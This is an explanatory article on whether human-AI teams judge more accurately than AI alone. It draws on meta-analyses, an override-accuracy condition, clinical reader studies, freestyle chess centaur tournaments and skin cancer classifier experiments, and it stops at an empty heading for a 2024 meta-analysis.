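# Do human-AI teams judge better than AI alone? The evidence from chess, medicine and other expert work

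## What it means for a team to beat AI alone

Researchers use "human-AI team" to mean a person and an AI system that work on the same problem and produce one answer. For example, a radiologist reads a scan alongside a program's reading, a judge decides on bail with a risk score, or a loan officer sees a predicted chance of repayment. In many of these settings the person makes the final decision, and a common argument for this is that a person and a machine together judge more accurately than the machine alone. Researchers can test that claim by scoring the person, the machine and the pair on the same work. Legitimacy and accountability are separate reasons for keeping people in charge, and these scores don't measure them. Testing the accuracy claim became urgent in 2024, when GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, scored higher by itself on written patient cases than doctors who had access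 to it.

### Augmentation and complementarity

People count two different results as success for a human-AI team. Augmentation means that the team scores higher than the human alone. Complementarity means that it scores higher than both the human alone and the AI alone. "AI alone" here means the system's own answers on the same cases, unaltered by any person. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call complementarity "synergy" and observe that most people tacitly expect it of a human-AI team, since otherwise one would just use whichever is better.

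In an experiment they discuss, AI help made people more accurate on two tasks, but the team beat the AI alone on only one. Participants came from the same pool and used the same interface, and the AI was 73% accurate on both tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI's help, a gain of 14 percentage points that still left them 4 points below the AI alone. When classifying images of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with help, which was better than either people or the AI alone. Researchers who report only that "doctors improved with AI" could be describing either situation.

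Much of the literature doesn't compare teams with AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI, but only 171 included a score for the AI alone. Teams beat unaided humans by 0.53 standard deviations on average. In the 171 comparisons with an AI score, teams fell an average of 0.35 standard deviations short of whichever party was better alone. The same researchers' 2024 review covered mostly older, non-generative systems and included only experiments that scored the human, the AI and the team. It found similar results, with teams 0.64 standard deviations above the human alone and 0.23 below the better party. The newer figures should be treated with some caution because AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results also vary too widely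 between experiments for an average to show how teams perform on a particular task, such as reading mammograms. Given these averages, though, the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that teams in a particular field outperform both the human and the AI alone.

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that the measure is relative, so a poor clinician and a poor program can meet it by being less bad together than either is alone. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) uses a stricter benchmark, comparing the team with an imaginary referee who picks the better of the person's and the AI's answers in every case. A person who only chooses between their own answer and the AI's can at best equal that referee. The comparison shows how much potential gain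 a team leaves unused, but the referee is not a real option, so the ordinary benchmark is the relevant one for an institution choosing between AI alone and AI under human review.

### The override condition

Suppose a person reviews every answer that an AI system gives and may change any of them. Let A be the AI's accuracy, r the share of its errors that the person corrects, and s the share of its right answers that the person spoils. Without the person, the share of right answers is A. Useful overrides, in which the person replaces a wrong answer with a right one, add (1 − A)r. Harmful overrides, in which the person replaces a right answer with a wrong one, take away As. So:

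team accuracy = A + (1 − A)r − As

The team beats AI alone only if (1 − A)r is larger than As, which rearranges to:

r/s > A/(1 − A)

The right-hand side is the odds that an AI answer is correct. A better AI leaves fewer errors to fix and more right answers that the person could wrongly change, so the person must be better at telling the two apart for the team to match the AI alone. The figures below are illustrative and don't come from a study.

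| A | r | s | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Right answers spoiled per 1,000 cases | Team accuracy | r/s | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 40 | 45 | 0.895 | 8 | 9 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 40 | 18 | 0.922 | 20 | 9 |
| 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 8 | 19.6 | 0.968 | 20 | 49 |

The reviewer in the first row looks useful by any everyday standard. They catch two errors in five and damage only one right answer in twenty, and the team still loses half a point. A more careful reviewer, in the second row, gains more than two points. Put that same careful reviewer beside an AI that is right 98% of the time and the team loses again, because the required ratio has gone from 9 to 49. With r at 0.40, s would have to stay below about 0.8%, or one right answer in roughly 120. Even someone who caught every error would only break even if they spoiled one right answer in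 49. (Nothing guarantees that r and s stay put as A rises. The errors that remain may be harder to spot, and people may meddle less with a system they have learned to trust.)

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a version of the same condition in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* If the AI is more accurate than the person, and the final answer is always the shared one when they agree, the team beats the AI alone exactly when people who stick with their own answer over the AI's are right more often than wrong. They also publish counts from seven clinical studies in which clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis and then gave a final one. Those counts are enough to work out the overrides, defined here as cases where the AI's diagnosis was right and the final one wrong, or the reverse.

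| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Useful overrides | Harmful overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 203 | 249 |
| Electrocardiograms | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 72 | 102 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 414 | 702 |
| Endoscopy, small-bowel inflammation | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 339 | 360 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 546 | 360 |
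| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 1,199 | 424 |
| Spinal X-rays | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 55 | 25 |

The team beat the AI in three of the seven studies, and in all three the clinicians alone were already slightly better than the AI. In the other four, where the AI was better, the team did better than the clinicians alone but worse than the AI. The counts from Campagner and colleagues suggest that the problem in those four studies was underreliance (rejecting the AI's right answers) more than overreliance (accepting its wrong ones). In each of the four, nearly all the harmful overrides came from clinicians who started with a wrong diagnosis and kept it after seeing the AI's right one. Clinicians gave up a right diagnosis for the AI's wrong one far less often (21 cases on the knee scans, against 238 in which they kept a wrong diagnosis). Campagner and colleagues call the pattern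 a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes people's willingness to correct it, but the knee radiologists corrected 66% of the AI's errors, compared with 42% for the endoscopists assessing colorectal lesions. The radiologists did worse than the AI because they also rejected 20% of its right answers, compared with about 5% for the endoscopists.

The comparison so far treats all errors as equally serious. Vaccaro and colleagues note in their 2024 review that in radiology or bail decisions a few rare errors may do far more harm than the rest, so a person who prevents them could be worth including even if average accuracy falls somewhat. If the errors a person removes matter ten times as much as those they introduce, the required ratio in the last row of the illustrative table falls from 49 to 4.9. But this argument for including a person needs evidence that people catch the most harmful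 errors in particular. In medicine that usually means looking separately at sensitivity, the share of diseased cases correctly flagged, and specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared.

### Where a human contribution can come from

A person can improve on an AI's answers because they have information the AI lacks, because they make different errors from the same information, or because they can tell when to reject its answer.

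Information is the most intuitive of these. A radiologist may have talked to the patient, while the program has only the image. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, created a similar gap in an experiment where an AI estimated house prices from tabular data and the human participants saw its estimate together with a photograph of the house. The photograph helped the teams beat both the AI alone and the humans alone. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) extends this idea to any information that one party's decisions carry and the other party does not use.

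The AI's value to a doctor therefore depends on how much evidence they share. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a signal as the fall in expected loss for someone who uses it as well as possible. The AI's value to a doctor is the value of both signals together minus the value of what the doctor already had. This may be close to zero even for an excellent AI if it repeats the doctor's own evidence. In practice it can be negative, because people tend to treat advice as if it rested on new evidence. A doctor who adds a blood test to a recommendation that already reflects it counts the test twice. In the model, when the overlap is high enough, the assisted doctor is not the best choice at any level of AI accuracy. As accuracy rises, the best choice switches directly from the doctor alone to the AI alone. This is a theoretical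 result, but it explains how accurate advice could make a competent person's judgments worse.

Two parties with identical information can still err on different cases, and how much their errors differ sets a practical ceiling on r. A person who would have missed everything the AI missed can correct little. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, argue that above some threshold of correlation between the two parties' errors, no method of merging their answers by confidence can beat the better party. In their example, two radiologists with the same training, each 75% accurate, gain nothing from pooling their answers when the correlation is 0.80 but could gain when it is 0.40. It is plausible that teams gain less when their errors are more correlated, but the exact threshold is less reliable. The simple formula for it holds only for accuracies near 50%,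 and the paper's remark that near-perfect partners need almost uncorrelated errors is hard to reconcile with a threshold that rises with accuracy.

For a team to beat AI alone, it is also not enough that the human and the AI make different errors. The radiologists' first diagnoses of the knee scans were right in 73% of the cases that the AI got wrong, close to their overall accuracy of 76%, so their errors were nearly independent of the AI's. The endoscopists were right in only 52% of the cases that the AI got wrong. By this measure the radiologists had far more to offer, but of the two teams, theirs was the one that did worse than the AI alone.

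That leaves judgment about when to override the AI. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures of this in 2023, which are described in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024). Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their answer when they start right and the AI is wrong. Relative AI reliance is how often they switch when they start wrong and the AI is right. By the counts from Campagner and colleagues, the knee radiologists usually kept their first answer whether it was right or wrong, holding firm in 91% of the first kind of case and switching in only 16% of the second. The endoscopists held firm in 64% and switched in 77%.

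This judgment is hard to teach through an on-screen display. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people assess used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and specifications. Some participants also saw what the system concluded from each source separately. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two sources agreed. Participants still followed the advice more when they saw agreement, and they did not change their behaviour when they saw conflict. Explanations can cause a similar problem. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) reports experiments with more than 1,500 participants in which explanations of the AI's suggestions raised team performance when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, for almost no net gain. In the terms of the override condition, such displays lower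 s and r together, but the team needs the gap between them to widen.

### Three ways to combine a person and a machine

In the usual arrangement, the person decides after seeing the AI's advice. More than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues worked this way, and r and s describe this arrangement directly. In some versions, the person commits to an answer before seeing the advice, which lets researchers see whether the advice changed it.

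The second arrangement is routing, in which a rule decides which cases go to the AI and which to a person. The combination beats AI alone whenever the person is more accurate than the AI on the cases they receive, which is possible even if they are less accurate overall. They also cannot make the AI's answers on the other cases worse, because they never see them. The difficulty is that the rule has to recognise the AI's weak cases before anyone knows the correct answers. There was little direct evidence on routing in 2024. Only 3 of the more than 100 experiments in the review assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, and their small average gain could be due to chance. *AutoAnalysis* reports that a division of labour is associated with better results, but its analysis of such conditions is exploratory and cannot show cause.

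A formula can also combine answers that the person and the AI reached separately, for instance by averaging their probabilities or by following whichever party is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, assume that both parties are calibrated, meaning that events to which they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. They prove that any fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a yes or a no will still do worse than the weaker party in some settings, unless it in effect always follows the same one. This can happen because calibration holds on average over all cases. Among the cases where the AI disagrees, a doctor who is 95% confident may be right much less often than that. The theorem does allow one party to overrule the other when it is completely certain, as with an obvious blunder. It also does not rule out success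 where the two make independent predictions, or where designers have data on how both behave on the same cases and learn from it whom to follow.

A routing rule gives the AI the final say on some cases, and a merging formula gives it to neither the person nor the AI. If either arrangement beat AI alone, that would show that people still have something to add, but it would be weak evidence for letting them overrule the AI whenever they choose.

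### What a fair test needs

In a fair test, the human, the AI and the team judge the same cases with the same information and are scored the same way, and the researchers plan the AI-alone arm in advance.

A fair comparison tests the team and the AI alone on the same cases, because accuracy depends heavily on difficulty. An AI's score on its developer's test set is a poor guide to how it would have done on 60 difficult scans that a hospital chose for a reader study. In a reader study, clinicians interpret a fixed set of images whose correct diagnosis is known. The version of the AI matters too, since a team that worked with last year's model has not been compared with this year's.

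Equal information is harder to arrange, and sometimes harder to define. If doctors see the patient's history and the program sees only the image, the team may win because of the history rather than the doctors' judgment. Whether that counts as a human contribution depends on whether the AI could have had the history too. Hemmer and colleagues deliberately withheld the photograph of the house from their AI, but an AI can use photographs, as the used-car system of Mishra and colleagues routinely did. A fair report therefore has to state what each party saw, and a test supports a lasting human role only if it uses information that the AI could not easily receive in practice.

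Scoring can also distort the comparison in less obvious ways. When a program outputs a probability, researchers must choose a cut-off before they can count its errors. That choice trades sensitivity against specificity, so the same program can appear to miss too many cases or raise too many false alarms. When answers are free text, graders may mark them differently if they know which came from a machine. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues asked researchers to report results for the human, the AI and the team on the same well-defined metrics, which would prevent much of this distortion.

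Finally, researchers have to plan the AI-alone arm before they see the results. If they add it afterwards, even honest researchers can choose the prompt or cut-off that gives the more appealing result. They should also use a real system where possible. Five of the seven clinical studies in the table above used a simulated AI, which lets researchers control how often the advice is wrong, but clinicians may find invented errors easier or harder to catch than a real system's errors.

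## Chess players with computers against computers alone

Much of the confidence in human-AI teams comes from chess. Between 2005 and 2008, people who chose their moves with the help of chess programs competed in online tournaments against programs playing alone, and won the finals. These players, who competed individually or in small groups, became known as centaurs. The programs, or engines, were already stronger than the best human players, so the human was clearly the weaker partner, yet the results looked like complementarity.

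### From Deep Blue to the freestyle tournaments

In 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ in a six-game match. The Los Angeles Times' *If a Machine Can Win at Chess, What Good Are We?* recounts that Kasparov blamed human intervention in the machine. A one-point margin over six games was also thin evidence of which side was stronger, but later engines removed the doubt. By 2015, according to Lipton and Regan's *Playing Chess With the Devil*, engines on ordinary laptops were rated well above 3,100 on the Elo scale, while the best humans struggled to reach 2,900. A player rated 200 points below an opponent can expect about 24% of the points.

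In 1998 Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a format he called Advanced Chess, in which each player could consult a computer during the games. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010), he explained that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Both players had a computer and no computer played alone, so the match could show only how assistance changes a contest between two humans.

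The PAL/CSS freestyle tournaments came closer to comparing players who used computers with computers alone. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight of them between 2005 and 2008, and the German magazine *Computer-Schach und Spiele* ran them on an internet chess server. Participants could use any software and hardware and ask anyone for advice. At first, they could also let an engine play without them.

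Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Stephen and Cramton, won the first event using three home computers. Their report, *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), gives their US ratings as 1,381 and 1,685, which is ordinary club level. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that two entries ran on Hydra, a specialised chess supercomputer, and neither reached the quarter-finals. The only machine to reach them without human help then lost to a grandmaster with a weaker computer, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*.

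Kasparov concluded from this that how well a team organises its work with the machine can matter more than the person's skill at chess or the computer's power. His conclusion has been influential, but it rests largely on this one tournament. Stephen and Cramton won the final by beating the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov in one game and drawing the other three. Had they drawn that game too, the match would have gone to a tie-break. Nobody separated the effect of their "process" from that of their opening preparation or luck. The idea that chess skill matters little has broader support. In 2022, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch compared the same players' results in human and freestyle tournaments and found no correspondence between the two.

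The later tournaments favoured centaurs less clearly. In the second, in 2006, Vigi Varkey won the main event with 7½ points out of 8 by letting the engine Rybka play without intervening (ChessBase, *Before the 3rd PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament on June 16-18*). A centaur using Hydra won the eight-player final that followed, and another unassisted Rybka came third. The organisers then lengthened the games. Arno Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster who competed in these events and reported on them, explained in *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* that this would let human participants play a more constructive role. In 2007 a 32-processor machine playing alone finished first among 112 participants in the sixth tournament's qualifying stage but only sixth in the final, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007).

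From the seventh tournament on, the organisers barred automatic play. ChessBase's *Eighth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament with $16,000 prize fund* justified the ban partly by technical problems and partly by the spirit of freestyle chess, and added that humans with machines had proved considerably stronger than engines alone. That may well have been true of the finals, but unassisted engines had twice won the larger qualifying events, and because of the ban the last two tournaments could not test the claim.

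### What the people did

Centaurs could influence a game before it started by choosing the opening. Stephen had played hundreds of engine games to test the line that he and Cramton used in their one win against Dobrov. At move 7 they also chose the more common of two moves because they expected him to answer it without much thought. By move 16 they had two minutes more than they started with, thanks to the time bonus for each move, while he had used about six of his sixty minutes. This preparation contributed to winning, but part of its value lay in surprising an opponent, which is unusual in other expert work.

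During the game, a person could also direct the engine's search. An engine cannot examine every line to the end, so it may dismiss a good move whose benefit appears only many moves later. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) describes a game from a later tournament in which Black missed a winning queen check. The win depended on a rook sacrifice whose benefit appeared about ten moves later. On a test machine, the engine Stockfish needed three minutes to find the check. When someone entered the check and the next few obvious moves, Stockfish found the sacrifice in about half a minute. Another engine, Houdini, needed 80 minutes even to list the check as slightly promising. The example also shows how centaurs failed, since the player had three and a half minutes and missed the win by trusting the engines' evaluation that the position was level.

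The players' best-known job was choosing between engines that recommended different moves. Stephen and Cramton usually narrowed each decision to three moves or fewer, investigated different lines separately, and compared the results in two engines, Shredder and Fritz. They sometimes overruled both. At move 23 of the game they won, almost every engine rated a quiet pawn move highest, but they moved their queen to force Dobrov to put his own queen on a worse square. Their win does not show that overruling the engines helped, because the pawn move might have won too.

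Lipton and Regan offer a simplified explanation of how a weak player could judge between two strong ones. Suppose an engine plays perfectly except in a single position. Its user cannot evaluate positions, but can try each legal move and let the engine play both sides from there to the end of the game. If the engine's recommended move leads to a loss and another move leads to a win, the user plays the other move. Except in some awkward cases where lines of play run into each other, the user then plays perfectly, even though neither partner does so alone. With two or more errors, the procedure becomes slower and harder to prove correct, and Lipton and Regan leave several versions open.

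A reader of Lipton and Regan argued that a group of independent programs usually beats any one of them, so a centaur with several engines should be compared with a program that combines the same engines without human help. The tournaments never made that comparison under controlled conditions. A centaur who beat a single engine may have won more because of a second engine than because of human judgment.

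Human involvement also had drawbacks. Nickel notes that centaurs lose time operating their software, enter wrong moves and misread the analysis. An engine playing alone can keep calculating while its opponent thinks, and no human interrupts its search just before it finds the right move.

### Measuring the quality of the moves

Tournament scores depend on pairings, hardware and opening preparation, so Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, compared the moves themselves. In *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014) used the engine Rybka 3 to evaluate the reasonable moves in each position. A move's error was the gap in value between the engine's first choice and the move played. A statistical model then converted the errors and the agreements with the engine into an Elo-type rating, taking into account the positions the players had faced.

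The freestyle sample was 129 games from the finals of the fifth, sixth and eighth tournaments. For the engines alone, Regan and colleagues used 84 games between seven leading programs of the same period, run on standard computers by a testing group called CEGT. They added 90 games from the 2013 TCEC, a championship for engines. The ranges below extend two standard errors on either side of each estimate.

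| Sample | Rating, all moves analysed | Rating, up to move 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Centaurs, 2007–08 | 3,106 (3,078–3,133) | 3,112 (3,084–3,141) |
| Engines alone, 2007–08 | 2,985 (2,954–3,016) | 3,056 (3,023–3,088) |
| Engines alone, 2013 | 3,083 (3,062–3,105) | 3,096 (3,072–3,120) |

Over all moves, the centaurs led the engines of their day by 121 rating points, which predicts a score of about two-thirds in a match. The engines' games ran much longer, however, and excluding moves after move 60 cut the lead to 56 rating points, which predicts a score of 58%. The smaller lead is still about 2.6 standard errors from zero, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

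A bigger worry is that many freestyle teams had used earlier versions of Rybka, so using Rybka 3 as the reference engine may have inflated their ratings. Regan had already raised this problem in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a broader study that used Stockfish 4 instead. It covered 4,374 performances of at least 100 moves each, 850 of them from the PAL/CSS events. When he ranked those 850 alongside a similar number by engines from the same years, centaurs took 85 of the top 100 places for agreement with Stockfish's first choice, but slightly fewer than half for average error.

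Agreement is the less convincing of the two measures. Regan and colleagues found that centaurs' games contained more forcing positions, in which one move is clearly better than the rest. Their model predicted that a player rated 2,500 would pick the reference engine's first choice 54.5% of the time in the centaurs' positions and 50.0% in the engines'. Some of the centaurs' higher agreement therefore came from the kind of game they played. The error measure, in contrast, may favor the engines, because the CEGT engines had two hours for their first 40 moves, while freestyle players had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game plus a few seconds per move. This evidence makes a modest human contribution in 2007–08 plausible, but its estimated size depends heavily on the measure used.

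### How a weaker partner can add value

*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025; first released in 2024) simulated a human-computer chess team using programs for both roles. Maia, a network trained on human games to play like a strong amateur, stood in for the human. Its partner was Leela, a network that learned only by playing itself. Neither looked ahead beyond the current position. When they proposed the same move, the team played it. When they disagreed, a "manager" picked one of the two moves. The team played 1,000 games against Stockfish with each type of manager.

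In the first experiment, Leela was slightly weaker than Maia, scoring 35% alone to Maia's 40%, with a draw counted as half a win. Choosing between them at random scored in between. With a separate copy of Stockfish as manager, the team scored 48%. A much deeper search by that copy raised the team's score to no more than 50%, although at its deepest setting it would have scored 94% playing alone. Shoresh and Loewenstein suspect that it chose moves that were good only if a player as strong as itself followed them up. The team scored 54% when the manager was a network that had learned from past games when to rely on each partner and was not given the moves they proposed.

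A weaker partner can help if it is better in some positions and the manager can recognise enough of those positions. Knowing the partners' strengths mattered more than being an excellent player, which fits what successful centaurs (people who play chess with computers) said about their own work.

The gain shrank as the gap in strength between the partners grew. Shoresh and Loewenstein kept Maia fixed and paired it with three successively stronger versions of Leela, against stronger opponents. With either kind of manager, the team still beat Leela alone at the smallest gap, but not at the two larger ones. An "oracle" manager, which could simulate the rest of the game with the opponent's actual replies, still made large gains by following Maia in a small number of decisive positions. No real player has that information, and part of the oracle's gain may come from exploiting a known opponent.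 In terms of the override condition, even a much weaker partner could correct some errors, but a realistic manager could not find those cases without also replacing too many good moves.

The study offers a useful account of how a centaur's advantage could arise and disappear, but it tested no people. A human player can also do much more than choose between two proposed moves.

### Whether the advantage ended

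Regan and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the advantage of centaurs (human-computer teams) "does not survive to today", because the engines of 2013 played about as well as the centaurs of 2007–08. That comparison shows how quickly engines had improved, but not that people no longer helped, since a centaur in 2013 would have had the new engines too.

The Freestyle Battle of 2014 gave a more direct comparison. Before each round, the thirty invited participants could choose whether to play as a centaur or leave the game to an engine. After 18 of the 29 rounds, Nickel reported that centaurs led engines 53½–42½ in the 96 games between them, with 24 wins, 59 draws and 13 losses. That is 55.7% of the points, equivalent to a rating advantage of about 40 Elo. The centaurs had White, which moves first, in 54 of the games, and weighting the two colours equally lowers their score to 54.4%. Even without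 that correction, their score is only about 1.8 standard errors above even, treating the games as independent.

The hardware was also unequal. One private engine running on very powerful machines tied with the centaurs over 30 games, with four wins each. Most of the centaurs' lead came from games with White, and Nickel thought their advantage almost vanished when they gained nothing from the opening. Regan and colleagues reported in a footnote that their preliminary analysis of the event found no gain in move quality over engines alone. By 2014, any advantage was small enough that scores and move analysis led to different conclusions.

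Correspondence chess is the best remaining place to look for a human contribution. Players have days for each move, and the international federation's rules let them consult engines but require them to make the final decisions themselves. Almost nobody loses at the top level. Jon Edwards, an American player, won a recent world championship final with two wins and draws in all his other games. The two wins reportedly came when one opponent entered the wrong move and another withdrew.

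Edwards nevertheless believes he contributed something. He told the magazine *New In Chess* that engines are poor at long-term planning, such as deciding where the pieces belong and which exchanges to aim for. In one game, he spent 38 moves manoeuvring to force an opponent to advance a pawn by one square, a plan he thought no engine would find. The game ended in a draw after 119 moves. Other players say they look for mistakes in published opening analysis and steer opponents towards them, or tell the engine which lines to search more deeply.

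Sceptics reply that more computing power would do the same. A plan that an engine would never consider may be no better than the engine's own choice, and people may keep playing correspondence chess because they enjoy it. The argument about plans is weaker in a position like Edwards's, where the engine rates the game as level and doesn't rate one harmless move above another. A person with a distant goal could at least create a chance for the opponent to go wrong. But Edwards didn't win the game, and the effect of such plans on results is unknown. Measuring it would require a champion's complete setup to play against the same engines on the same hardware, with a novice entering the engines' moves.

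The evidence suggests that AI alone overtook the best centaurs some time in the 2010s in games of ordinary length, but it doesn't allow a much more precise date. Many accounts say 2017, though no controlled match appears to support that. Such a match would have to give both sides the same engines, hardware, opening material and time, and include enough games to detect a small difference. A tournament victory by an unassisted engine would not be enough, since Varkey's Rybka won one in 2006, when centaurs were supposedly dominant. The evidence from 2014 suggests that the centaurs' advantage was already hard to detect before 2017, and correspondence players' accounts leave open whether a small advantage remains at very long time limits.

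Software can now choose between engines, the job centaurs were best known for. *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* describes a system that Tom Zahavy and colleagues announced in 2023. They combined up to ten versions of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, each trained towards a different strategy, and when one approach got stuck the system turned to another. It beat AlphaZero alone, both in play and on puzzles designed to defeat conventional engines. This supports the objection to the freestyle results, because it shows that a human isn't needed to choose well between engines that make different errors.

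### What chess can and cannot show

In chess, everyone agrees on who has won. In medicine or lending, people may disagree about which outcome is best, or about how much worse one kind of error is than another. We can't learn from the results of human-computer chess teams whether people are good at those judgments.

The human and the computer also both see the whole board. The human has nothing like the patient's history or the photograph of the house, so chess lacks the most intuitive reason for including a person. The freestyle results suggest that a weaker human could still help for a time without private information. The loss of that advantage is weak evidence about work in which the person knows something the AI does not. It is also a poor guide to how long people will remain useful in medicine, where nobody can check a treatment decision by playing out the case a thousand times.

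Finally, frequent draws make small differences in strength hard to detect. In the 2014 tournament, 72.5% of the games between centaurs were drawn, and the share seems to be much higher at the top of correspondence chess. If nine games in ten were draws and a team won twice as many of the remaining games as it lost, it would score only 51.7%, and it would need roughly 360 games to put that result two standard errors above an even score. If top-level centaurs still had an advantage of that size, a championship final would be too short to reveal it.

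## Skin cancer: dermatologists with image classifiers

As in chess, the person and the program see the same thing in most skin cancer experiments, in this case a photograph of a mark on the skin. Doctors usually take it through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that shows structures just below the surface. The task is to identify the lesion, for example as a melanoma or a harmless mole, or at least to judge whether it is malignant. Researchers usually check the answers against histopathology, in which a pathologist examines the removed tissue under a microscope. Doctors don't cut out every harmless mole, though, so researchers often accept other evidence that a lesion is benign. In the test set used in the best-known experiment, pathology established the diagnosis in 786 of 1,511 cases. Most of the others were lesions that had not changed in 18 months (458) or straightforward ones on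 which experts agreed (260).

### The 2020 experiment

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues recruited 302 readers from 41 countries through an online platform, including 169 board-certified dermatologists, 77 dermatology residents and 38 general practitioners. Each batch had 28 images, four for each of seven diagnoses. Readers diagnosed a lesion unaided, then saw one form of help and could change their answer.

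The researchers compared four forms of help. The first showed the probability a neural network gave each of the seven diagnoses, and the second showed only its probability that the lesion was malignant. The third showed similar images with known diagnoses, which the network had picked from a database. The fourth used no AI and showed how earlier readers' votes had split.

Seeing the network's seven probabilities raised readers' accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. Earlier readers' votes also helped. The malignancy figure and the similar images didn't help, although they came from the same network. A malignancy figure can't distinguish a melanoma from a basal cell carcinoma. Readers took an average of 16.5 seconds to use the similar images, compared with 4.6 seconds for the probabilities, and tended to ignore the images over time.

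Less experienced readers gained more, though the correlation was weak (−0.18). The least experienced changed 26.0% of their diagnoses, and the experts changed 14.7%. Tschandl and colleagues counted readers as confident when they answered faster than their own average. Experts gained 13.4 points when they were not confident and nothing when they were (a change of −0.7 points, give or take about six). The researchers suggest that confident experts should ignore the AI or not use it. That would save time, but only 15 readers had more than ten years' experience. The lack of a gain also doesn't show that these experts were better than the AI when they were confident.

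In a follow-up with 155 readers, the researchers altered some of the network's correct advice, swapping its probabilities so that they favoured a wrong diagnosis chosen at random. Readers gained a median of 9.5 points from genuine advice and lost a median of 6.3 from false advice, which misled experts too. Anyone who always followed the false advice would have scored zero on those images, so readers evidently rejected much of it. A network's real mistakes are probably harder to reject than random ones, because they tend to occur on lesions that do look like something else.

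The largest gain, 31.5 points, came on pigmented actinic keratoses, patches caused by sun damage. Maps of the network's attention suggest it helped most here because it relied more than usual on the skin around the lesion, where the damage also shows, while people tend to look at the lesion itself. When a lecturer taught 189 medical students to check the surrounding skin, their recognition of these patches rose from 32.5% to 47.3%. The students were repeating the same test, so having seen it before may explain part of the rise. Still, people could learn some of what the network contributed and then use it without the network.

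### Whether the team beat the network

According to the abstract of the 2020 paper, good AI support made diagnosis more accurate than either the AI or the physicians alone. The paper's figures don't support this for single readers. The network's average score across the seven diagnoses was 77.7%, and the assisted readers scored 77.0%. The network's plain accuracy was higher, at 80.3%, but more than half of the test images were ordinary moles. Readers saw equal numbers of each diagnosis, so the average across diagnoses is the fairer comparison. The network's score has a margin of more than seven points either way, so the result is effectively a draw. By the override condition, a reader working with an AI at this level must correct its errors at about 3.5 times the rate at which they spoil its right answers to match the AI alone, and these readers fell just short of that.

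The claim does hold for a different kind of team. For 600 images that at least three people had rated, the researchers simulated small groups by drawing three to five readers' answers at random and taking the most common one. Single readers averaged 64.8% on these images, the groups 73.7% and the network 76.9%. Averaging each group's votes with the network's probabilities gave 81.0%. This is good evidence that people and the network made different errors. But a formula combined the answers, so no doctor could overrule the AI, and the study compared several people plus a network with one network alone. As with the chess teams that used several engines, some of the gain may come from combining more judges, and a group of different networks would have been a tougher comparison.

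A year earlier, Hekler, Utikal and colleagues (2019), in *Superior skin cancer classification by the combination of human and artificial intelligence*, had also merged human and machine answers by algorithm. Their network and 112 dermatologists from 13 German university hospitals independently sorted 300 biopsied lesions into five categories. A second algorithm then combined the two diagnoses, taking into account the certainty of each. The merged answers were right 82.95% of the time, compared with 81.59% for the network alone and a lower share for the dermatologists alone.

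The gain over the network was therefore 1.36 percentage points, about four lesions in 300, or 7% of the network's errors. That is too few to rule out chance. Even if merging had changed only four answers and corrected all of them, the result would be as likely as four coin flips all landing the same way, which happens one time in eight.

For classifying lesions as malignant or benign, merging the dermatologists' answers with the network's raised sensitivity from 86.1% to 89% but cut specificity from 89.2% to 84%. A clinic could get a similar trade from the network alone by lowering its cut-off for calling a lesion malignant. Hekler and colleagues also made a fairer comparison by setting the network's sensitivity to 89%. Its specificity was then 81.5%, 2.5 points lower than that of the merged answers.

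### The 2024 meta-analysis

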